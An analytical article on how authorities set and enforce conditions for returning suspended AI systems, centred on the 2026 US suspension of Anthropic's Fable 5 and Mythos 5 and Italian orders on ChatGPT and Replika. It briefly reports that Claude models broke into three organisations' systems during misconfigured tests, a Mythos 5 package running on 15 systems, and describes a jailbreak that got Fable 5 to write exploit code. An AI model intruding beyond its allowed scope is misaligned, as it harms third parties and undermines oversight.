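# Enforcing outside conditions on the return of a suspended AI system

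## What suspension and conditional return involve

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce barred the AI company Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without an export licence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

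Fable 5 returned to general use within three weeks, subject to conditions. Authorities elsewhere have done much the same with chatbots and driverless cars. They take an AI system out of use, or effectively force its operator to do so, and allow it back once the operator has made changes and accepted future duties. Setting these conditions is easier than enforcing them, because the operator knows far more about its system than the authority does and has the strongest reason to please the authority just before the system returns.

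### Terms

A *suspension* is an outside order that takes an AI system out of use for some or all of its users, or an act that such an order makes unavoidable. An order can lead to a suspension without mentioning one. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to limit its processing of Italian users' personal data. OpenAI then blocked Italian users from ChatGPT, according to IRIS Merlin, a database of European media law. The Commerce order covered only foreign nationals. Whether Anthropic had to cut off everyone else is open to some argument, since the evidence that it could not sort its users comes from Anthropic itself. But the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports that Anthropic had as little as ninety minutes to comply, and it is hard to see how it could have arranged a narrower cutoff in that time.

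The *authority* is the outside regulator, ministry, court or government department that sets the conditions. The *operator* is the company or public body that runs the system and must meet those conditions. A third party, or another arm of the same department, may do the testing.

A *pre-return condition* is something the operator must do before the system may be used again. A *continuing condition* is a duty that binds the operator after the return. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Italian authority's order on ChatGPT, contains both among its nine points. OpenAI had until 30 April to meet points 1 to 7. It had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, give people tools to object and to have errors corrected or erased, stop relying on contract as its legal basis for training on users' data, and put an age gate at the first login.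 Points 8 and 9 required an information campaign in the Italian mass media by 15 May and a plan for age verification by 31 May, with the roll-out to start by 30 September. Both kinds of condition therefore covered the protection of minors. ChatGPT could return with an age gate that relied on users stating their own age, and tools to verify that age could follow months later.

A promise becomes a condition when the authority makes the system's return, or a renewed suspension, depend on it. By that test, the commitments Anthropic made to get the US controls lifted are continuing conditions, even though it volunteered some of them. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Spencer Fane, lists three from the Commerce Secretary's letter of 30 June: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases, and to inform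 it of malicious activity. Their specific terms remain undisclosed.

A *reservation clause* states that the authority may suspend the system again if circumstances change or a commitment is broken. An operator controls whether it keeps its commitments, but not whether circumstances change. The letter of 30 June allows Commerce to bring the licence requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". An earlier letter, of 26 June, let a list of approved organisations have Mythos 5 again; the reservation that Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes from it mentions only changed circumstances. The Garante reserved further action, urgent if necessary, in case OpenAI carried out the measures badly, and separately left room for any action its unfinished investigation might call for. A wide "circumstances"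 trigger gives the authority freedom, but an operator that keeps every promise can still lose its system, so keeping promises benefits it less.

*Claimed compliance* is what the operator, or an authority relying on the operator, says the operator has done. *Observed compliance* is what tests, inspections or incident records by others show. The distinction depends on where the information comes from, not who repeats it. When ChatGPT returned on 28 April 2023, the Garante published a statement, carried by the Italian news agency ANSA (2023), that drew on a note in which OpenAI described its own measures. The statement is evidence of claimed compliance, even though a regulator published it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is a mixed case. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the new safeguards, but Anthropic reports their verdict,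 "extraordinarily strong", in its own summary.

A company's claim to have met the conditions for return can still conflict with a regulator's findings long afterward. Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, told the Garante in July 2023 that it had met all six conditions for Replika's return to Italy, according to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). In May 2025, Garante privacy's press release *AI* reported that the authority's technical checks had found Replika's age verification still deficient in several respects.

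### The stages, in order

A case goes through suspension, negotiation, correction, testing, return and monitoring. It ends when the conditions are lifted or the system is suspended again. In practice, the stages overlap and cases sometimes skip one.

Suspension tends to come fast. The Garante's order of 2 February 2023 against Replika bound Luka as soon as the company received it, and the letter that Anthropic received gave no specific details of the security concern behind it. Negotiation therefore starts with the operator finding out what would satisfy the authority. In the US case, the two sides held intense daily talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. In the ChatGPT case, OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 3 April, met its commissioners by video on 5 April and sent letters on 6 and 7 April. The conditions followed on 11 April, twelve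 days after the original order. Luka waited 140 days for its conditions from the same authority under the same regulation. Part of the difference may be that Luka responded more slowly. In the Garante's account, Luka's first reply was a letter of 3 March, a month after the order, and the company first asked for the order to be revoked at the end of that month.

The *correction* is the change to the system or its safeguards that is meant to fix the problem that led to the suspension. It need not change the model. Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller automated system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful, against the *jailbreak* (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) that had alarmed the government. OpenAI's correction in Italy consisted mostly of notices, web forms and a changed legal basis. Operators often start on the correction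 before they know the conditions. Luka had already described an age gate in March 2023, along with a cooling-off period to stop minors from simply entering a new date of birth, and the Garante's order of 22 June then required both. A condition that repeats what the operator has already offered is easy to agree on, but it gives the authority little beyond the power to enforce it.

Next, somebody should test whether the correction works, though this stage is the one most easily reduced to a report from the operator. Under the ChatGPT order, OpenAI had to tell the Garante by 30 April how it had addressed points 1 to 7, and it risked a fine if it did not answer. The order provided for no trial of the tools before the return. It suspended the limitation from the date on which OpenAI complied, without a separate approval step. The authority explicitly left one check until later. OpenAI had to choose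 between consent and legitimate interest as its legal basis for training on users' data, and the authority kept the power to review that choice afterwards, according to Garante privacy's *ChatGPT*, a press release of 12 April 2023.

The system's return can be partial, limited by user group, territory or function, as it was with Mythos 5. Monitoring of the continuing conditions then lasts, in principle, until the authority releases the operator from them.

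In practice, release from the conditions is the vaguest stage. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reports that in April 2023 the Garante suspended the effect of its limitation on ChatGPT rather than revoking it, and that its investigation continued after the service returned, under a task force of European data protection authorities. In the US case, Spencer Fane points out, the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal. An operator in either position has its system back but does not know when, or whether, its conditions will end.

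### Leverage before and after the return

During the suspension, delay favors the authority. The system stays off until the authority agrees to its return, and the authority doesn't have to prove anything more to withhold that agreement. Meanwhile, the operator loses revenue and customers every day. If each day offline costs the operator *d*, and it expects that refusing a condition would add *n* days to the suspension, it will accept any condition that costs it less than *n × d*.

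Once the system returns, the default reverses, and the system runs unless the authority acts. To act, the authority must notice a breach, establish it, and accept what a second suspension would do to people who have gone back to relying on the system. The June 2026 withdrawal disrupted commercial customers who had no notice and no say, and Axios reported that it weakened the cyber capabilities of allies. The Commerce Department also drew criticism. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders, by the Atlantic Council's count, signed an open letter arguing that Fable 5 posed no unique danger. Within six days the department also received a letter from Congress, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), about what appeared to be a significant new use of its export control powers.

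An authority will suspend a system a second time only if the harm it fears from the breach exceeds the combined losses to users and to itself. For smaller breaches, the threat of suspension is not credible, and the operator can estimate this threshold. The operator's expected loss from breaking a condition is *p × S*, where *S* is its loss from a new suspension and *p* is the probability that the authority both discovers the breach and is willing to suspend. *S* may be as large as before, but *p* is smaller because the authority is unwilling to suspend over minor breaches.

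If this is right, the operator should have to meet the most important demands, and the authority should check that it has, before the system returns. Conditions that continue after the return need a penalty that the authority can use in practice. The Garante's handling of Replika fits this argument. It found that the age checks were still inadequate, and it announced a €5 million fine and an order to comply, but no new block. This is only one case, though, and the infringements the Garante established dated from February 2023, so it is weak evidence.

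The argument also has limits. Users lose out during the first suspension too, and when the authority's own side wants the system, delay hurts both parties. That may help to explain why Commerce let approved organisations back to Mythos 5 after two weeks, while Fable 5 was still offline. An authority never has much leverage over an operator that does little business in its country and can stay away. A first suspension also makes the threat of another more credible, and Spencer Fane's lawyers read the US reservation clause as an implicit threat that any perceived breach could bring a repeat. An authority that has only suspended its original order, as the Garante did, also has less to do to restore it. These points reduce the change at the moment of return but do not remove it, because the authority still has to move first after the return.

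### Pauses and bans

A developer's own pause can look the same to users as a suspension imposed from outside. TLT (2026), a law firm's monthly briefing, reports that OpenAI pulled its next-generation model over alignment failures, meaning cases where the model did not behave as intended. A developer that pauses its own model sets the terms for its return, judges whether it has met them and can change them without asking anybody. Outsiders may publicly press it to keep its word, but they have no order to enforce.

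A ban with no route back has no return conditions to negotiate. From 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act prohibits placing on the market any system intended to generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Such a system stays prohibited unless its intended purpose changes. For general image tools, where such output is merely foreseeable and reproducible, William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the prohibition applies only if the system also lacks adequate safeguards, so a provider can avoid the ban by adding them. This resembles a pre-return condition, but it binds every provider through general law, and no authority has to negotiate a return with a particular operator.

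### The cases

Six cases recur below. Three of them are Cruise, which ran driverless taxis; DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot; and Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. The rows for these three have no cited document, and their durations are approximate.

| Case | Authority | Reason | Time out of use | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy (2023) | Garante (data protection) | No information notice; no legal basis for collecting personal data | About four weeks, to 28 April | Notices, tools to object and correct, new legal basis, age gate |
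| Replika, Italy (2023) | Garante | Risks to minors; no age verification | More than five months | Age gate with cooling-off period, updated privacy notice, plans for stronger age checks |
| Cruise, California (2023) | Department of Motor Vehicles | Safety of driverless cars after a collision with a pedestrian; misleading safety information | From October 2023; driverless service did not return | Steps set by the department for reinstating permits |
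| DeepSeek, South Korea (2025) | Personal Information Protection Commission | Handling and transfer of users' data | About ten weeks, new downloads only | Changes to privacy policy and data transfers |
| Grok, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines (2026) | Communications and cybercrime authorities | Sexualised images of real people | About one to three weeks, by country | Safeguards or assurances against such images |
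| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, United States (2026) | Department of Commerce | Reported jailbreak of Fable 5 | Fable 5: 18 or 19 days; Mythos 5: two weeks for approved organisations | New classifier; commitments on risks, releases and reporting |

The reasons in the ChatGPT row come from the Garante's announcement of 31 March 2023, which the local news site VareseNews (2023) reprinted. The exact date of Replika's return is uncertain, but on 14 July 2023 Luka still described reactivation as a future event. The two figures for Fable 5 differ because Spencer Fane counts to the letter of 30 June that lifted the controls, while the Atlantic Council counts to the next day, when users could open the model again.

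## The withdrawal and return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public, with classifiers that sent many requests about cybersecurity or biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only programme for defensive cybersecurity. Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026) that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing in early June.

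In two accounts, neither from an official, people close to Anthropic claim that the government knew about the release beforehand. One told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval for the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company claims only that Anthropic gave notice of the release several times and the government did not object.

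### The order of 12 June

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt the model that bypassed its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios.

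An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time, the government gave the company ninety minutes to take both models down and offered no details beyond a "national security threat". The Atlantic Council's figure of ninety minutes probably comes from this call. By Anthropic's account, the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The company therefore had more than ninety minutes, but still only an evening to work out which of its users were foreign nationals.

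Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order as a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The licence requirement extended to foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. It applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for ignoring it, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times. He also explained how to apply for a licence. The models returned through negotiation, and no licence application appears in public accounts of their return.

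Bloomberg and Reuters both saw the letter, but they differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Bloomberg reported that the letter gave no basis for the restrictions and only cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Reuters reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Both reports can be right if Lutnick named a legal category of risk without giving the facts that put these two models in it. That would also fit Anthropic's complaint about the missing details.

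### The government's account

Officials later explained the controls in interviews and on social media. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI and crypto czar, wrote on X on 13 June that the administration had told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that Amodei had called it no serious risk and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Sacks said the administration had issued the controls reluctantly and hoped that Anthropic would repair Fable 5 so that it could return soon, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). He denied that the controls were linked to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted the company after it refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

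Senior White House officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, citing Politico, reports that Amodei's arguments did not persuade officials because they felt that Amazon's findings were "proof". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official says the company claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached.

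The government's technical argument is that the bypass was serious. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround in Fable 5 that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced Mythos 5. If so, the worry was reasonable. Only safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, and Anthropic had held an earlier Mythos model back from wide release because of its hacking abilities. An official who hears from six companies within a day that those safeguards have failed, and then hears from the developer that the failure is unimportant, has some reason to act before checking. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models before releasing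 them.

Semafor reported a further concern that China might copy the model through distillation (training another model on its outputs). It had also reported US concern that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider.

### Anthropic's account

Anthropic disputes both the severity of the bypass and the account of the phone calls. Its statement of 12 June described a narrow technique that had found a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It said no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once. Anthropic argued that narrower jailbreaks exist for every safeguard in the industry, so government recalls over them would halt nearly all new releases.

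On 30 June Anthropic published more specific test results. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had, and all eight models tested, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos, only routine defensive work that Fable 5's classifiers block as a precaution. On 12 June, however, the company had mentioned only the discovery of vulnerabilities and left out the exploit code, so its first public account was milder than the one it later confirmed.

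A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within fifteen minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The source also said the first call contained no details, only a request to pull Fable 5 within ninety minutes.

### Weighing the two accounts

The public evidence on severity somewhat favours Anthropic, but most of it comes from Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She thought the researchers had asked the questions that ordinary defenders ask. She is an outside expert, but Anthropic gave her the report.

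The government has put much less on the record. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said another part of the department does that work and cited CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. No government evaluation from before 12 June is publicly known.

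Still, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that this particular output gave an attacker little that was new, but leaves open whether the technique could get more out of a stronger model. An administration official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. On that view, it hardly matters that Haiku 4.5 can write the same code. Anthropic replies that the technique reached only low-risk behaviour, but an outsider would need both the Amazon report and Fable 5 as it stood on 11 June to check that.

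The two sides' accounts of the phone calls conflict less than their tone suggests. Both agree that before the government issued the order, it asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down, and that Anthropic argued the finding was minor. They disagree about whether anybody explained the finding first, and whether Anthropic refused a repair or only a takedown. In an 18 June letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether Commerce had sought a voluntary pause or repair, and whether it had given the company the facts and a chance to respond. Without a record of the calls, these points remain unresolved.

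### The return, from 15 June to 1 July

Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross also attended. Lutnick held regular calls with the company. Over the following days Tom Brown, a co-founder and the chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials. Amodei took a hands-off role, and people familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that this had reduced friction. Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. No other general statement of the condition for return has become public. The members of Congress had asked for an answer by 26 June on what criteria Commerce would use to restore access and who would decide.

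On that day Lutnick wrote to Brown, removing the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The list included more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies, by Semafor's count. In the letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", Axios reported. Fable 5 stayed under the controls.

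Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it has fewer safeguards. That order makes more sense if the main worry was who could reach the model than if it was only the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick wrote of "diversion risks", the danger that a model reaches users other than the intended ones. A list of approved US organisations addresses that danger directly, while a better classifier only limits what unintended users could get from the model.

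On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a post on X he cited BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, and wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, with the new classifier in place. It capped subscribers' use of the model at half their weekly limits until 7 July, but no public evidence connects the cap to the government.

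From 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give any customer access to Mythos 5. It still limited the model to approved organisations and wrote that it would "continue to coordinate with the government" on extending access to its other domestic and international Glasswing partners. Part of this is Anthropic's own policy, since it had never offered Mythos 5 to the public. But it probably also kept clearing customers with the government because another order was possible. Bove, in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), points to that risk too, and to the public share offering for which Anthropic had recently filed. It is unclear when the international partners regained access. Anthropic added a note on 1 July that access to both models "is now restored", without mentioning them.

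It is not publicly known what satisfied the government, and Axios, Fox Business, and Wingrove and Metz all reported at the time that this was unclear. The only technical change Anthropic has described is the classifier, which targets a bypass of Fable 5. The reason BIS came to accept foreign access to Mythos 5 between 26 and 30 June is not public.

### The public terms

Lutnick's letter of 30 June contains three commitments, on security risks, releases and malicious activity, which DW also lists. The commitment on releases is the broadest. *Fable is Back*, a newsletter post by Alberto, has the longest public quotation of the letter, in which this commitment covers "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models". The phrase "future models" matters most, because the order of 12 June had named only two models. Alberto reads it as making the government a gatekeeper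 for everything Anthropic releases from now on. The text does not go that far, since it obliges Anthropic to "work diligently" with the government and does not mention a veto. But the reservation clause comes close to giving the government one, because Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement on Mythos and Fable if it is unhappy with how Anthropic handles a successor. The Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who also saw the letter, quote the clause in full.

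In its own post on the same day Anthropic made four commitments:

- Pre-release access. For models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, government partners get early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the evaluators.
- Information sharing. Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, hand over new safeguards for independent testing, and share its threat reports before it publishes them.
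- Joint research. Anthropic will set up dedicated teams for shared government priorities and allocate "significant" computing power to government testing and research.
- A common industry bar. It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic wrote that the four items in its post reflect both existing work and new proposals, so not all of them are concessions. Its list and the one in Lutnick's letter overlap on releases and on reporting misuse. Joint research and the industry bar have no counterpart in the published parts of the letter, and proactive detection of risks has no separate heading in Anthropic's post. These differences matter because the reservation clause allows Commerce to act if Anthropic fails to keep "its commitments", which most naturally means the ones in the letter. It is unclear, perhaps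 even to the two parties, whether failing to supply the promised computing power would also count.

### After the return

Anthropic claimed that the new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It did not publish the number of attempts behind the figure. CAISI's favourable verdict, as Anthropic reports it, covered both the old safeguards and the new. If that is accurate, the government's own testers praised the safeguards that had provoked its order, which is awkward for the government, and their verdict is poor evidence that the correction made a difference. No statement from CAISI itself has come to light, though it may have made one. Jacobs, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*, also reports that CAISI evaluated both versions,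 but quotes nobody from CAISI.

After the correction, the classifier blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, as Anthropic admitted at once. In a follow-up post after the return, Anthropic explained what its cyber classifiers are meant to block. It classed vulnerability-finding that other models can already do as "low-risk dual use", which it did not consider highly concerning and blocked largely as a safety margin. So in its own view, Anthropic was blocking something close to harmless, and it had good reason to stop when it could.

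At the end of July, the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an independent test of four leading models' safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber misuse. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, defined as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, and estimated that finding one would cost an attacker more than $14,000. GPT-5.6 Sol also held up, but the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were each broken for under $300. FAR.AI warns that its result does not prove a model is safe, because the test assumed a low-effort attacker and did not try every attack.

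The model that Commerce had forced off the market was one of the two hardest to break. This result supports Anthropic's general claim about its safeguards, but it is weak evidence about the 30 June classifier, because FAR.AI was looking for broad bypasses and the Amazon bypass was narrow, at least by Anthropic's account. FAR.AI also published no comparison with the pre-suspension version of Fable 5.

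A day after FAR.AI's publication, Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure, which involved no jailbreak by a user. Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into the systems of three real organisations during Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests, some of which dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems.

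Lutnick's letter is broad enough to cover the incident, since Anthropic had agreed to detect and address "security risks associated with the models". Anthropic arguably did so by finding the intrusions and disclosing them a month after the return. But a company with proactive detection would arguably have noticed tests that began in April before July, although the commitment dates only from 30 June. It is not known whether Anthropic told the government before it told the public, or whether Commerce considered using the reservation clause. Commerce did not publicly use the clause, and Fable 5 stayed available. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing its increased uncertainty after these disclosures, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the next models.

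Meanwhile Anthropic had begun to loosen its biology safeguards. At launch it had blocked almost every biology question to Fable 5. On 7 August it released a rewritten classifier that cut these interventions by about 85% in its own testing, allowing the model to answer questions about symptoms, lab results or school biology. The classifier still blocks dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design and hands them to Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that users had complained of sessions stopping partway through harmless tasks. Anthropic consulted experts inside and outside the company about the change and doesn't mention the government. Biology played no known part in the June order, so the change breaches no public term of the agreement,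 but the agreement also has terms that aren't public.

On 1 September Anthropic released the successor models, Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks the same work on compiled programs, which is more typical of attackers. Some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*.

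Most of what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do was find vulnerabilities. A classifier that blocked this behaviour helped to end the suspension. Two months later, Anthropic released a stronger model that permits much of the same behaviour by design. The company had argued since June that such work is harmless when other models can do it too, and it may be right. It had also promised to refine the classifier and reduce false positives. But none of the public terms obliges Anthropic to keep blocking the behaviour. Commerce may have agreed to the change under the commitment on future releases, or may have learned of it from the announcement.

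Anthropic had outsiders test Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, and the results were good. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on them and got no complete working exploit out of Fable 5.1 alone, though in four sessions its testers obtained one by adding a weaker model. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. An automated attacker from Gray Swan extracted useful information for two of 200 harmful or dual-use queries. All three were working with Anthropic, which names no government body among the testers of these safeguards. The government may still have had access, since Anthropic promised to give it access but never promised to say publicly that it had done so.

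### The commitments, one by one

The table compares each commitment, and the correction, with the public evidence up to early September 2026. "No verdict" means the evidence supports neither compliance nor breach.

| Commitment | Who could verify it | Public evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction: block the reported bypass | CAISI, Amazon | Anthropic claims a block rate of over 99% and reports CAISI's approval; no CAISI statement found. Fable 5.1 permits vulnerability-finding in source code | Claimed for Fable 5; no independent confirmation found |
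| Letter: detect and address security risks proactively | Government, outside testers | FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had entered three organisations' systems | Mixed |
| Letter: work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, including for future models | Commerce | No agreed protocol found. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September with no public account of the government's part | No verdict |
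| Letter: report malicious activity to the government | Recipients in government | None found | No verdict |
| Post: early government access to models and safeguards | CAISI and other evaluators | CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before its return, by Anthropic's account. None found for Fable 5.1 | No verdict |
| Post: share jailbreaks, misuse patterns and new safeguards quickly | Recipients in government | Anthropic opened a programme through which researchers can report jailbreaks to it. Nothing found on what it passes on | No verdict |
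| Post: teams and computing power for joint research | Government partners | No team, budget or amount of computing power found | No verdict |
| Post: a common industry bar | Anybody | Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks and used its terms for Fable 5.1. No adoption by another developer found | Begun |

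## Choosing a legal instrument for the conditions

Commerce put Anthropic's commitments in a private letter, which is one reason so few of them can be judged. Outsiders cannot check terms they have not read, and no law sets a penalty for breaking them. An authority can rarely choose its instrument freely, because it has to use whatever power the law gives it over the system. But the instrument determines who can enforce a condition, what happens after a breach, and how the condition ends.

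### Data-protection orders

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives each national data protection authority the two powers that a conditional return needs. Article 58(2)(f) lets the authority limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. Article 58(2)(d) lets it order a company to bring its processing into line with the law, in a specified way and by a specified date. The Garante's handling of ChatGPT fits this pattern, since it limited processing and then issued demands with deadlines.

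Disobeying such an order is itself an infringement. Article 83 allows a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The authority only has to show that the company disobeyed the order, although any harm affects the size of the fine. The authority can therefore punish a small breach without switching the service off, which helps make up for the leverage it loses once the system returns.

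Users can complain to the authority, take it to court if it ignores them, and sue the company directly. A suit against the company is based on the GDPR, not on the authority's order, but data-protection conditions mostly spell out duties that the GDPR already contains. A user could therefore sue over a refusal to erase data even if the authority had stopped pursuing the matter. The company can appeal the order to a national court, and national law decides whether the order stays in force during the appeal.

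A GDPR order normally has no end date. Once a company has its main EU establishment in one country, that country's authority takes the lead, and others can act alone only in urgent cases, for up to three months. A GDPR order also covers only personal data. The Garante could demand an age gate because the GDPR protects children's data, but it could hardly use the same power against a model that writes exploit code.

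### The EU AI Act

The AI Act treats an AI system, the product that people use, separately from a general-purpose model, on which many products may run.

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national market surveillance authority evaluates any AI system that it has reason to think endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. The authority restricts or bans the system on its national market only if the operator fails to do so. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states, and if none of them objects within three months, all member states must take matching measures. The operator therefore gets a chance to correct the system before it is suspended, whereas in Italy and the United States the suspension came first.

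The Act sets no separate fine for defying an Article 79 measure. Operators are fined for the duty they broke, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover in most cases. Many of those duties do not apply yet because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as William Fry notes. The new ban on AI-generated intimate images already applies, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. Individuals and organisations can complain about a breach or go to court themselves, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

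The Commission's AI Office, rather than national authorities, supervises systems that a company builds on its own model and those built into the largest online platforms, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Grok appears to fall into both groups, since it runs on its maker's own model inside X.

The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and then, under Article 93, request measures such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling it. Although these are called requests, Article 101 allows a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to comply. The provider can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the EU, which may cancel,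 reduce or increase it.

Article 93 also lets the AI Office open a "structured dialogue" with the provider of a model that poses a systemic risk. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding by formal decision and close the matter. This resembles what Commerce and Anthropic did by letter, except that it ends in a legal decision. But as adopted in 2024, Article 101 does not expressly list breaking a binding commitment as grounds for a fine, while the EU's Digital Services Act does so for online platforms. The Commission could fine the provider for the underlying infringement and count the broken commitment against it, or argue that a binding commitment is a requested measure. Neither approach has been tested in court.

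So far the Commission has mostly requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) or 29 August (Mondaq). On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Draft procedural rules would let any of six investigative steps restart the five-year limitation period for fines, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Operators would see the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

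### Consent orders, permits and blocks

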